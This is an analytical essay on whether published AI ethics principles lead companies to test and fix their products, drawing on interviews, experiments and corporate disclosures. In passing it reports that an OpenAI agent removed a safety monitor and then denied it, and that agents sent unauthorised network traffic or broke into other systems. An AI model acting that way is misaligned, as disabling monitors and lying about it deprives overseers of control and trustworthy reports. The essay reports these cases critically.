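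The five values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec sound rather like the guidelines of 2018. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, remarks that few people would disagree with them and that they often conflict. He considers the new version similar to the old one overall, with many detailed rules still in place. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. If he's right, the examples will also make poor tests, because passing them all wouldn't show how a model handles a real conflict between honesty and care.

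Changing the Spec's text doesn't guarantee a change in the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, although the Spec already prohibited lying. In March, OpenAI had listed several reasons for such gaps: training can lag behind the text, it can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

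Microsoft is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which puts human control ahead of capability and under which a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it can't account for the behaviour of any model already on sale.

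That makes it a good subject for an experiment. Microsoft could train two copies of the same model, one with the code and one without, and run the same tests on both. A developer can come close to rerunning a model's history this way, which nobody can do for a company and its ethics board. The experiment would show whether the text changes the model, but not whether writing 37 pages made Microsoft's staff test more or less.

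### Choosing the successes

The main weakness of this case is that its supporters choose the examples. Lundgren accuses Munn of cherry-picking, but he relies most on the SHERPA guidelines, which he helped write. Those guidelines show what careful authors can produce, which may be very different from what a typical company publishes. Supporters also chose the examples of dangerous capabilities and the EU guidelines.

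A fairer method would be to start with a list of principles and trace what happened to each one. Corrêa and colleagues came close to this, and found practical tools in very few documents. Of the 17 principles they extracted, fairness, privacy and truthfulness now have fairly standard tests, but human dignity doesn't. Defenders could reply that tests take time and often appear in a different document, as they did in Europe, so a count made in 2022 was bound to be low. That reply is reasonable for a principle published in 2018, but it gets weaker each year the principle goes without a test.

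The biological tests and the Model Spec tests also had people whose job was to turn the words into a measurement. If a company publishes a principle but gives nobody that job, it's hard to see how the principle would lead to a test.

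## The case that incentives and authority inside companies explain the gap

On a third view, companies neglect practical work because of their incentives and who has authority, and talk about ethics neither causes nor fixes this. Technology companies reward people for launching on time and for getting more customers to use the product, and the people responsible for ethics usually can't stop a launch. This would still be true if a company dropped its principles. A company can therefore give someone the job of turning its principles into tests and still release products that fail those tests.

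### What ethics staff describe

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at companies with 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. The ethics staff's colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help. But product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to launch it, when a serious fix would delay the launch. The ethics staff could recommend a fix but not require it. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back them if they got in the way of a launch.

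Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, so any proposal that might lower those figures needed very strong evidence. One intern had to show that his company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by adding safeguards that reduced use. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising. Ethics staff got things done mainly through personal relationships, and each reorganisation broke up some of those relationships.

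Some of the trouble arose because the company had no pass mark, which had little to do with power. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people doing ethics work at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. Two participants who worked on generative AI said their companies already knew about some of the faults that made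 the news after release, but hadn't made fixing them a priority.

Ethics staff learned to present problems as matters of legal compliance or product quality to get them fixed. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any disagreement from executives. Another, who worked on fairness, said that if a fix would hurt the product and there was no apparent legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Problems that affected few users and broke no law therefore tended to stay unfixed.

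The participants also spent a lot of time giving presentations, running workshops and getting to know product teams, which Ahlawat and colleagues say took them away from measuring and fixing problems. Talk did take the place of practical work here, but the participants' lack of authority caused the talk, since someone who could order a fix would need fewer workshops.

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 people who work on AI and interviewed six in Britain. Although 91% of those surveyed thought it very important to design AI products ethically, only 13% thought executives should be responsible for it. Fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern. About a fifth had a code of conduct available and 24% would have found one useful, so there was little unmet demand for codes. Ethical design specifications, which are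 closer to instructions, were available to 13%, and 28% would have found them useful.

One interviewee said that people wanted to do the right thing, but "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". This counts against the view that incentives explain everything, because the power to veto a product does little to help someone who can't tell whether it is good enough.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt policies partly to look respectable to outsiders and then carry on much as before. A head teacher, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

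In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In the first, a policy has little effect on what people do. For example, a company announces that it will test for bias and nobody runs the tests. In the second, people follow the policy but it has little effect on the outcome, as when the company runs the tests, files the results and ships the same product. Bromley and Powell thought the second form had become more common because outsiders now demand transparency and treat an ignored policy as a moral failure. They expected it mostly where results are hard to measure, and Ali and colleagues think AI ethics fits that description well.

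One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues described something very close to the second form. The ethics team had built a fairness measure into the system the company used to compare product versions, but the participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

When a product has an obvious fault, critics tend to assume that nobody tested for it. If somebody did test for it and the company didn't act on the result, asking for more tests won't help much.

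Decoupling also doesn't require anyone to be cynical. One department can write principles it believes in while another works in good faith towards a launch date, and to outsiders the company will look much like one that is ethics washing.

### How a known problem gets dropped

Suppose the dictation company plans to launch its program on 1 June. The product manager's bonus depends on meeting that date and on reaching a million monthly users. In January her team chooses the recordings to train the program on, and doesn't consult the fairness team because no rule requires it to. On 10 May her team sends the finished program to the fairness team, where an analyst finds the 16% error rate for Glaswegians.

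Cutting the error rate for Glaswegians from 16% to 10% would take new recordings and eight weeks of work. If they make up 2% of users and the program gets 8% of words wrong for everyone else, the fix would reduce the overall error rate from 8.16% to 8.04%. Everyone at the company would notice a July launch, but hardly anyone would see such a small improvement in the overall figure. The product manager agrees that the gap is unfair but schedules the fix for the autumn release.

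The vice president who approves the launch reads a two-page summary that lists the fault as "accent performance: improvement planned". In July the company reorganises. The analyst moves to another product, and a new manager inherits 140 planned improvements and a target for new features. In the autumn, the program still gets 16% of Glaswegians' words wrong.

The company and its figures are invented, but the interviewees described late consultation, fixes spread over several later releases and frequent reorganisations. Nobody in the story lies or decides that Glaswegians don't matter. The problem gets dropped when the product manager postpones it to the autumn, because fixing it then depends on somebody remembering it and wanting to spend time on it. Quoting the company's principle to her wouldn't help, since she already agrees with it and thinks she is following it. If the launch needed the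 analyst's signature, the company would have to delay it or openly overrule the analyst.

The product manager might be right to launch in June. Most customers would get a useful program about five weeks earlier, and Glaswegians could use something else in the meantime. But the company pays her to care about the date and the number of users, so she isn't well placed to judge whether launching then is right.

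### How far to trust the interviews

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their companies' lawyers. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, which would make the companies look worse than they are. The interviews could also understate the problems, if the people with the worst stories were the ones who couldn't talk.

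Ethics staff also give only one side of the argument. Anyone whose job is to find problems will probably think the company fixes too few of them, and auditors and security engineers make similar complaints. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted they saw little of how product teams made their final decisions, so their accounts are good evidence that they lacked authority but weaker evidence of why managers overruled them.

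A little evidence comes from outside the ethics teams. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. A director who didn't work on ethics said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

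Interviews can show how a problem gets dropped, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need companies' internal lists of known faults, with the date someone reported each one and the launch date.

### Whether this still holds

The interviews by Ali and Ahlawat took place before most companies had safety frameworks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. Recent studies still reported understaffed teams and too little time for more than superficial bias checks.

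But more than 120 of the 161 studies also found that the people doing the work often lacked the expertise for it. Some applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. A company that cared more might pay for better training, but changing the incentives wouldn't immediately fix the lack of expertise. The studies are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 106 of the 161 used interviews and may well share the same biases.

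The review also found improvement. In early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and one study found that companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for bias. Since 2023, more companies have had specialist staff and regular testing procedures, and some have added good documentation to staff performance targets. If companies can improve this much while still putting launches first, incentives don't rule out progress. But staff said that laws, expected laws and customer demand were among the best ways to get management's support, which fits the incentives explanation.

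Deng and colleagues warn that some of the new procedures may be symbolic, and compare them with the personnel procedures American companies set up in response to anti-discrimination laws. Courts treated those procedures as evidence of good conduct even where employers' behaviour hadn't changed. A law can therefore also produce decoupling if it requires paperwork and nobody checks the results.

Two other recent studies complicate the picture of willing ethics staff and obstructive managers. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed five people inside one technology organisation. They had set out to help improve its responsible AI (RAI) tools, but found that the more pressing problem was technical staff who felt the process had little to do with them. In *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025)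 surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Managers were more likely than most other staff to report building ethics guidelines into development, though a manager who writes a guideline may not know whether anyone follows it.

Hardly any of this research covers the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places that researchers still need to study.

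### What the view predicts

Companies that say little about ethics should test more than similar companies that say a lot if talk displaces testing, and less if principles lead to practical work. On the incentives view, both groups should test about the same amount, as long as they face the same pressure to launch. A proper check requires comparing companies' conduct, but start-ups offer a hint. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups had even more trouble than large companies in making room for this work, although they are less likely to have an ethics team that could take the place of testing. That fits the incentives view, but start-ups also have less money, which might explain the whole difference.

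The view also predicts that giving a safety team a veto would do more than rewriting the company's principles. Company lawyers are the nearest thing to a test of this. They work at the same companies and under the same principles as the ethics staff, but when they say no, the product changes. However, part of their power comes from the penalties for breaking the law, whereas a chief executive who grants a safety team a veto can also take it back.

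A company with 20 product teams could test the prediction. It could give safety staff a veto over launches by ten randomly chosen teams, and give the other ten teams a carefully rewritten set of principles. After a year, it could count the serious known faults in the products each group had released. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments of any kind among their 161 studies.

A veto could go wrong, too. Product teams might describe their work as low-risk to avoid review. Reviewers will block too many launches if the company blames them for bad launches but never for needless delays. The veto would also need a release gate with a clear pass mark, or each decision would depend on who argues better.

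Some of the laws that give company lawyers their power exist partly because people spent years arguing about privacy and discrimination. This is a problem for the claim that talk neither causes the gap nor helps close it. Even if talk does nothing for a launch next month, it may change what companies have to worry about ten years later.

### Who can stop a release

The companies building the most capable models are under severe pressure to launch. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that many of them are start-ups with enormous losses, and that a start-up can lose its investors if it doesn't grow as promised. Their owners and managers probably worry about survival as well as beating competitors.

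Safety frameworks sometimes specify who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, under which the testing team tells senior leaders about any model that crosses a danger threshold. The leaders then approve the safeguards and make the "go/no-go decision". The quoted passage doesn't give the testers a vote. The assessment scored Amazon at 10% on whether it had designated people to advise and challenge management on risky decisions.

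In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that every developer should publicly name the person who can stop a release, not just recommend a delay. They compare this with a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. They also want proof that someone has used or tested this power, because until then it is "a claim, not a fact". They think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after someone objected, and they don't assume that more stops always mean better control.

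In the autumn of 2026, the largest developers did hold models back. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The same month, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

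These decisions disprove the crude version of the view, that companies always choose to launch. They don't show that safety staff have a veto, since the executives may have made the decisions themselves. They also came after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, when another accident could have been very expensive. Incentives can therefore explain both the launches that went ahead and the ones that didn't, which makes the view hard to refute. A better test would be whether safety staff could stop a profitable product over a fault that affected only 2% of its users, when there had been no recent scandal.

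The authority to stop work also doesn't help when nobody has recognised the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May 2026 but didn't understand the wider significance until an audit in July. An engineer with the power to stop the work in May might have seen no reason to do so.

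## Whether moral talk changes what people and firms do

The interviews with ethics staff can't show what the same companies would have done without any talk of ethics. Randomised experiments get closer to showing this, but most of the relevant ones come from outside AI. The best evidence about whole companies also comes from outside AI, from American chemical plants.

### Developers and a code of ethics

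*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment that Munn cites as evidence against ethical codes. In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined joining a company as lead developer and considered 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online. One was whether to download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

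About half the participants, chosen at random, learned that the company based its culture on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and read a short version of the code. The others learned only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

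The groups were too small to show that the code has no effect. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and cut pollution to legal levels only during those tests. Of the professionals who had read the code, 21 out of 49 said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 out of 56 who hadn't. The code's true effect on that share could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24.

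The choice of comparison group matters more for the displacement claim. Both groups heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement rather than with no mention of ethics. If any mention of ethics makes developers more careful or more careless, both groups would have changed in the same way and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

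McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, which may be more ethical than what they actually do. But 40% of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software, so they weren't all trying to look good. The same paper reports that in other fields, six earlier studies of simulated decisions found fewer unethical choices when people had a code of ethics, and two found no significant effect.

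At the end, participants answered a question about whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had agreed. If knowing about the case made no difference, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .013). But students were not randomly assigned to know about the case, and those who follow engineering scandals may be more cautious anyway. Researchers could easily test this by giving the story to a randomly chosen half of a new class. If those students were less likely to agree to write the software, a company might do better to teach its developers about a few notorious failures than to give them a list of values.

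### Can good works make people careless?

The displacement claim needs a reason why ethics talk would make a developer do less testing. Psychologists have suggested one, called moral licensing. In some studies, people tended to behave worse after doing something good or being associated with something good.

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, looked for this effect among people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They hired about 3,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to transcribe ten short passages of German from scanned images. Workers got 10% of their pay in advance and could cheat by taking the advance and never finishing, or by marking a readable image as unreadable, which let them skip it without penalty.

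Some workers also read that their employer was "committed to give back in meaningful ways" and would donate a sum equal to 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. One group of these workers also read that the donation was on behalf of the workers.

| What the employer told workers | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing about donations | 20.9% |
| It donates to UNICEF | 24.7% |
| It donates to UNICEF on the workers' behalf | 27.1% |
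| It donates to UNICEF (told before they accepted the job) | 22.6% |

Across the two groups who read about the donation after accepting the job, 25.9% of workers cheated. That is 24% more than in the group that heard nothing about it, or five extra cheats for every 100 workers. The published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports the same 24% increase, from just over 1,500 workers.

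The result may depend on the wording. The message that gave workers a share of the credit had a statistically significant effect by itself (p = .021) and the plain one didn't (p = .157), but the difference between the two wasn't significant. Most company statements about ethics more closely resemble the plain message. Engineers have also usually heard about a company's values before they join, like the workers in the last row, who didn't cheat significantly more than those who heard nothing.

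*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite with similar workers. Burbano and Chiles hired 697 people to make five market research calls for an eyewear company. They secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls were real. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, while others read about a two-for-one offer. The charitable message reduced false claims of having left a voicemail by about 0.37 per worker, out of five calls, after adjusting for differences between workers. It didn't reduce false claims for bonuses, which required workers to invent answers to a survey.

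In a later, larger experiment, Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, hired 3,907 workers to copy information into contact forms on five interior designers' websites, which the researchers again secretly owned. Some workers read that the employer tried to be honest, ethical and fair, others read that it gave 5% of its profits to good causes, and others read nothing about values. About 20% of all workers skipped at least one website. Each message about values reduced that share by about three percentage points.

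The evidence for that three-point reduction is weak. Without statistical adjustments, 22.0% of workers who read nothing about values skipped a website, against 20.4% of those who read the ethics message, a difference that could easily be chance. The adjusted figure also accounts for how long each worker spent on the job, which could distort the comparison because skipping websites makes the job shorter.

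In the same experiment, some workers were warned that the employer would review 5% of jobs for quality. Among workers who read nothing about values, this warning cut the share making false bonus claims from 10.7% to 6.9%. The ethics message alone cut it to 7.6%. Among workers who got both, the share was 7.3%, so the ethics message added nothing to the warning.

Burbano and Chiles suspect that the warning made workers feel distrusted, which kept them from feeling they shared the employer's values. They accept that there are other possible explanations, such as that the people who respond to an appeal to honesty are mostly the same people who respond to a threat of checks.

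### Whose good deed is it?

Burbano and Chiles think List and Momeni got their result because the wording of their message made workers feel personally generous, and their own data partly support this. Workers who said they often volunteered or gave to charity were three percentage points more likely to skip a website and four points more likely to claim a false bonus. Since people who have just cheated might exaggerate their good deeds, the researchers surveyed the same workers again four months later under another employer's name. About half replied, and the pattern held. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people's own good deeds may make them feel freer to cheat than their employer's good deeds do.

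If so, an AI company's published principles would be less of a danger than exercises that make staff feel they have personally done something ethical. A developer who has spent a day filling in an impact assessment has more reason to feel virtuous than one who has only seen a poster about fairness. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments did anything like an impact assessment.

The effect of moral talk may also depend on whether staff believe it. Before hiring anyone for the phone calls, Burbano and Chiles asked about 200 full-time American employees how they would behave in the same job. The charitable message slightly reduced the stated likelihood of lying about calls among people who thought the employer was doing good, but raised it by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale among those who didn't think so. These were answers about an imaginary job, and people inclined to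 cheat may have found reasons to think badly of the employer. But if the pattern is real, ethics washing could do the most harm among staff who don't believe it.

Earlier research on moral licensing can't settle the disagreement. List and Momeni cite a 2015 review of 91 studies that averaged only 81 participants each. Suppose a study splits 80 people into two equal groups, and 20% of the comparison group cheats. About 49% of the other group would have to cheat for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting licensing. Studies this small mostly miss effects of five percentage points, and the ones that do report an effect tend to exaggerate it.

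The online experiments are large enough to take seriously, and they suggest that a short message about values changes cheating by a few percentage points, in either direction. But all the cheating in these experiments hurt the employer. A developer who skips a bias test to launch on time may be doing what the employer rewards, and the harm falls on customers. Burbano and Chiles argue that talk of values works by bringing workers' interests closer to the company's. If the company most wants to launch on 1 June, a more loyal developer might test less.

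### Responsible Care and pollution

Chemical companies have tried something much like AI principles for long enough to measure the results. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it.

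*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. These are far more detailed than most AI principles, but they set no minimum level of performance. Companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without any stated amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the report, but no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

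King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. Members then cut their emissions, measured relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies mainly on data from companies that join or leave, and few did. King and Lenox concluded that the code had probably not helped, but were cautious about saying it had done harm.

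After 1990 the industry as a whole cleaned up faster than it had before the code, but members carried on at about their old pace and so fell behind non-members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the code drew outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't signed it. In that case, Responsible Care would have protected its members from some of the pressure that was making everyone else improve.

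Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company can harm others, because the public tends to blame the whole industry. This harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The companies seem to have got the protection they wanted for their shared reputation, whether or not they had earned it.

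Members and non-members may differ in ways that the emissions data don't capture, though. If companies that found pollution hard to reduce joined to get help, they would have improved slowly with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address this by finding plants whose owners had joined for reasons unrelated to the plant. For example, if a company with plants in New Jersey and Louisiana joins because of political pressure in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Any difference in pollution between the Louisiana plant and similar plants outside the scheme is then more likely to be due to the code.

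The method assumes that cleaner equipment in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. On that assumption, an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that members did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar non-members. In several analyses, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. The final version, covering 3,278 plants, estimated an average increase of 15.9% in members' total pollution.

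The estimates changed too much between drafts to be precise, but neither version suggests that the code reduced pollution on average. If the increase is real, it's the closest thing to displacement in this literature, since signing up to a code of good conduct would have led companies to behave worse than they otherwise would have. Even then, it wouldn't show that the code's words caused the increase, because membership also brought meetings, reporting duties and a better reputation, and the reputation alone might have been enough to let companies relax.

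### Accidents point the other way

The same two researchers got the opposite result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. They estimated that membership of Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. They counted only serious accidents, in which at least one person died or three went to hospital.

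The raw figures, however, show a higher accident rate at member plants. In the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. Their conclusion that the code helped depends on their estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without it, nearly four times the rate at non-members.

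Member plants may really have been that much more dangerous, since many handled hazardous chemicals. But the estimate again relies on finding companies that joined for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers used companies that already had to cut certain air pollutants by law, so joining cost them little extra. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

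A simpler method, which matches member plants with non-members that look similar in the data, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about seven fewer serious accidents a year across the 1,037 member plants. The code probably prevented some accidents, but 69% is likely too high.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the code reduced accidents but not pollution because of what each cost the companies. An explosion destroys equipment, leads to lawsuits and raises insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some explosions just by being more attentive. Workers also want to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and many of the pollutants were legal to release, so companies paid for improvements that benefited other people.

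If the same is true of AI, a voluntary code should work best against faults that hurt the developer. A coding agent that deletes a paying customer's files is like an explosion, because the customer complains at once and may leave. A hiring tool that rejects good applicants is more like legal pollution, because the applicants never learn why they were rejected and don't pay for the tool. Promises about fairness would then need outside enforcement more than promises about reliability would.

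Responsible Care also required plants to audit their own safety and chief executives to report to one another on their records. The audits and reports, rather than the ten principles, may have prevented the accidents, so a company that copied only the principles couldn't expect the same result.

### Public worry is not developer conduct

Another version of the displacement claim concerns attention rather than conscience, and holds that worry about one AI risk reduces worry about others. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent loss of concern about AI's present harms among people who had just read headlines about human extinction. That is good evidence against this version of the claim as it applies to the public. It also has some bearing on companies, because people who still care about bias can press lawmakers and developers to address it.

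But a team that is concerned about both problems may not have time to test for both. Suppose it has 400 hours before a release, and the full tests for bioweapons and for bias would each take 300. Even if the team's members worry equally about both, they have to leave 200 hours of testing undone. What they cut depends on what their managers ask for, what the law requires and which results will appear in the system card, none of which changes when they read five headlines.

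The interviews that Munn cites suggest that the gap between concern and conduct is also wide among developers. So if a survey found that talk of extinction leaves developers as concerned about bias as before, we would still learn very little about how many bias tests they ran.

A better experiment would give professional testers a product, a fixed number of hours and a list of possible tests. Half would first read a briefing on catastrophic risk, and half would read one on an unrelated technical subject. The researchers would then record how the testers spent their time. This experiment still wouldn't show what happens over several years if a company hires people who care mostly about catastrophe and promotes the ones who work on it.

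### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared real decisions about whether to release an AI product with and without moral talk. A large software company could do this with its own releases. For a random half of them, the product team would write a page before the launch review on how the product fits the company's principles. The other teams would spend the same time on an ordinary progress report. Everything else about the review would stay the same.

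To judge the result, the company would need an independent group to run the same tests on every product after launch, without knowing which teams had written about ethics. It couldn't rely on the number of faults each team recorded, because if writing about ethics made teams look harder, they would record more faults and their better-tested products would look worse. It would also help to record how many tests each team ran and how many faults it fixed.

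If 40% of products are normally released with a serious fault that the independent tests can find, the company would need between 700 and 800 releases in the study for an 80% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points. A company that updates hundreds of features a year could reach that number, but a developer that releases a few large models a year could not.

Even then, the comparison group would have heard about the company's values for years, so the study would measure the effect of a little more talk rather than the effect of talk compared with none. It would also miss any effect on budgets or the law.

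Companies with few releases may have their best chance to learn whether ethics talk affects testing when they introduce something new. A company that plans ethics training for 30 departments could randomly choose 15 to start this year, then compare how much testing the two groups do before the other 15 begin.

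## Whether AI companies do what they say

Without experiments like these, outsiders have to compare what AI companies promise with what they publish about their own conduct. Outsiders can rarely watch a test or read its full results, so most of their scores measure how much a company discloses. A company can therefore score badly if it keeps thorough tests private, or highly if it writes well about weak ones.

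### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight promises about AI to the White House, ranging from testing their models for dangers to protecting children. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the promises, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, though the published abstract gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the most recent to sign, scored lowest, with 13%.

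Eight of the sixteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Those 32 points raise the average for all sixteen by almost seven percentage points.

Other promises were too vague to score reliably. The researchers credited a company for any helpful step, even if the company was also doing something that counteracted it. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

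The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (A table in the paper lists the average as 23% because it gives Palantir full marks, while the text gives it zero.) But some of these companies hardly develop models, and the others have a good reason not to describe their security in detail.

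The answers about testing are more informative about the gap between talk and practice. All sixteen companies had published what their models could do, but only five had published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list, which included bias and discrimination. Only Google and Inflection, and not the high-scoring OpenAI, showed that their safety teams had enough resources or authority, which the ethics staff in the interviews often lacked.

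The companies had promised to report publicly on their models but had never agreed to publish the rest of this evidence, so a zero doesn't show that a company broke its word. Companies may also have earned points for things they would have done without the promise. Describing what a model can do, for example, is good advertising, and they would probably have done it anyway. The researchers suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done the same without it. Outsiders couldn't fully check the answer, but it would at least address the comparison on which the displacement claim depends.

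### Naming a risk and dealing with it

Most large companies have made no promises about AI to any government. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked at what such companies tell the public about AI's risks. They searched 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for mentions of 24 risks. A language model did the first sorting and people checked the results.

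Saeri and colleagues found that 68 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, and they estimate that only 38% of the largest 1,000 did. Of the largest 100, 71 described some action to reduce AI risk, so at least three did so without acknowledging any of the risks. The researchers had planned to match each action to the risk it addressed, but the companies rarely gave enough detail. If a bank announces that it has a responsible AI committee, for example, a reader can't tell whether the committee is supposed to prevent fraud, biased lending or leaks of customers' data.

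The companies acknowledged general risks much more often than specific faults. Forty-one of the largest 100 acknowledged a risk of discrimination, more than acknowledged any other risk. Only four acknowledged that a system might work less well for some groups than for others, as the dictation program does for Glaswegians. Eighteen acknowledged that AI might not work reliably, although nearly all of the 100 use AI in their business or products.

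Among the largest 100 companies, the 13 that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged more risks than the others, about eight each. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. Most safety frameworks, by contrast, cover some loss of human control and leave out discrimination. A developer can therefore discuss one set of risks in its annual report and promise to test for another.

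A panel of 272 experts had rated how severe each risk was likely to be by 2030, and their ratings had no clear relationship to how often companies acknowledged the risks. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that a race between developers might lead them to release unsafe systems. That may be because a company has little to gain from telling its shareholders that it is taking part in a dangerous race.

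The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it up. A company may also still follow a practice that its public documents don't mention. The researchers emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

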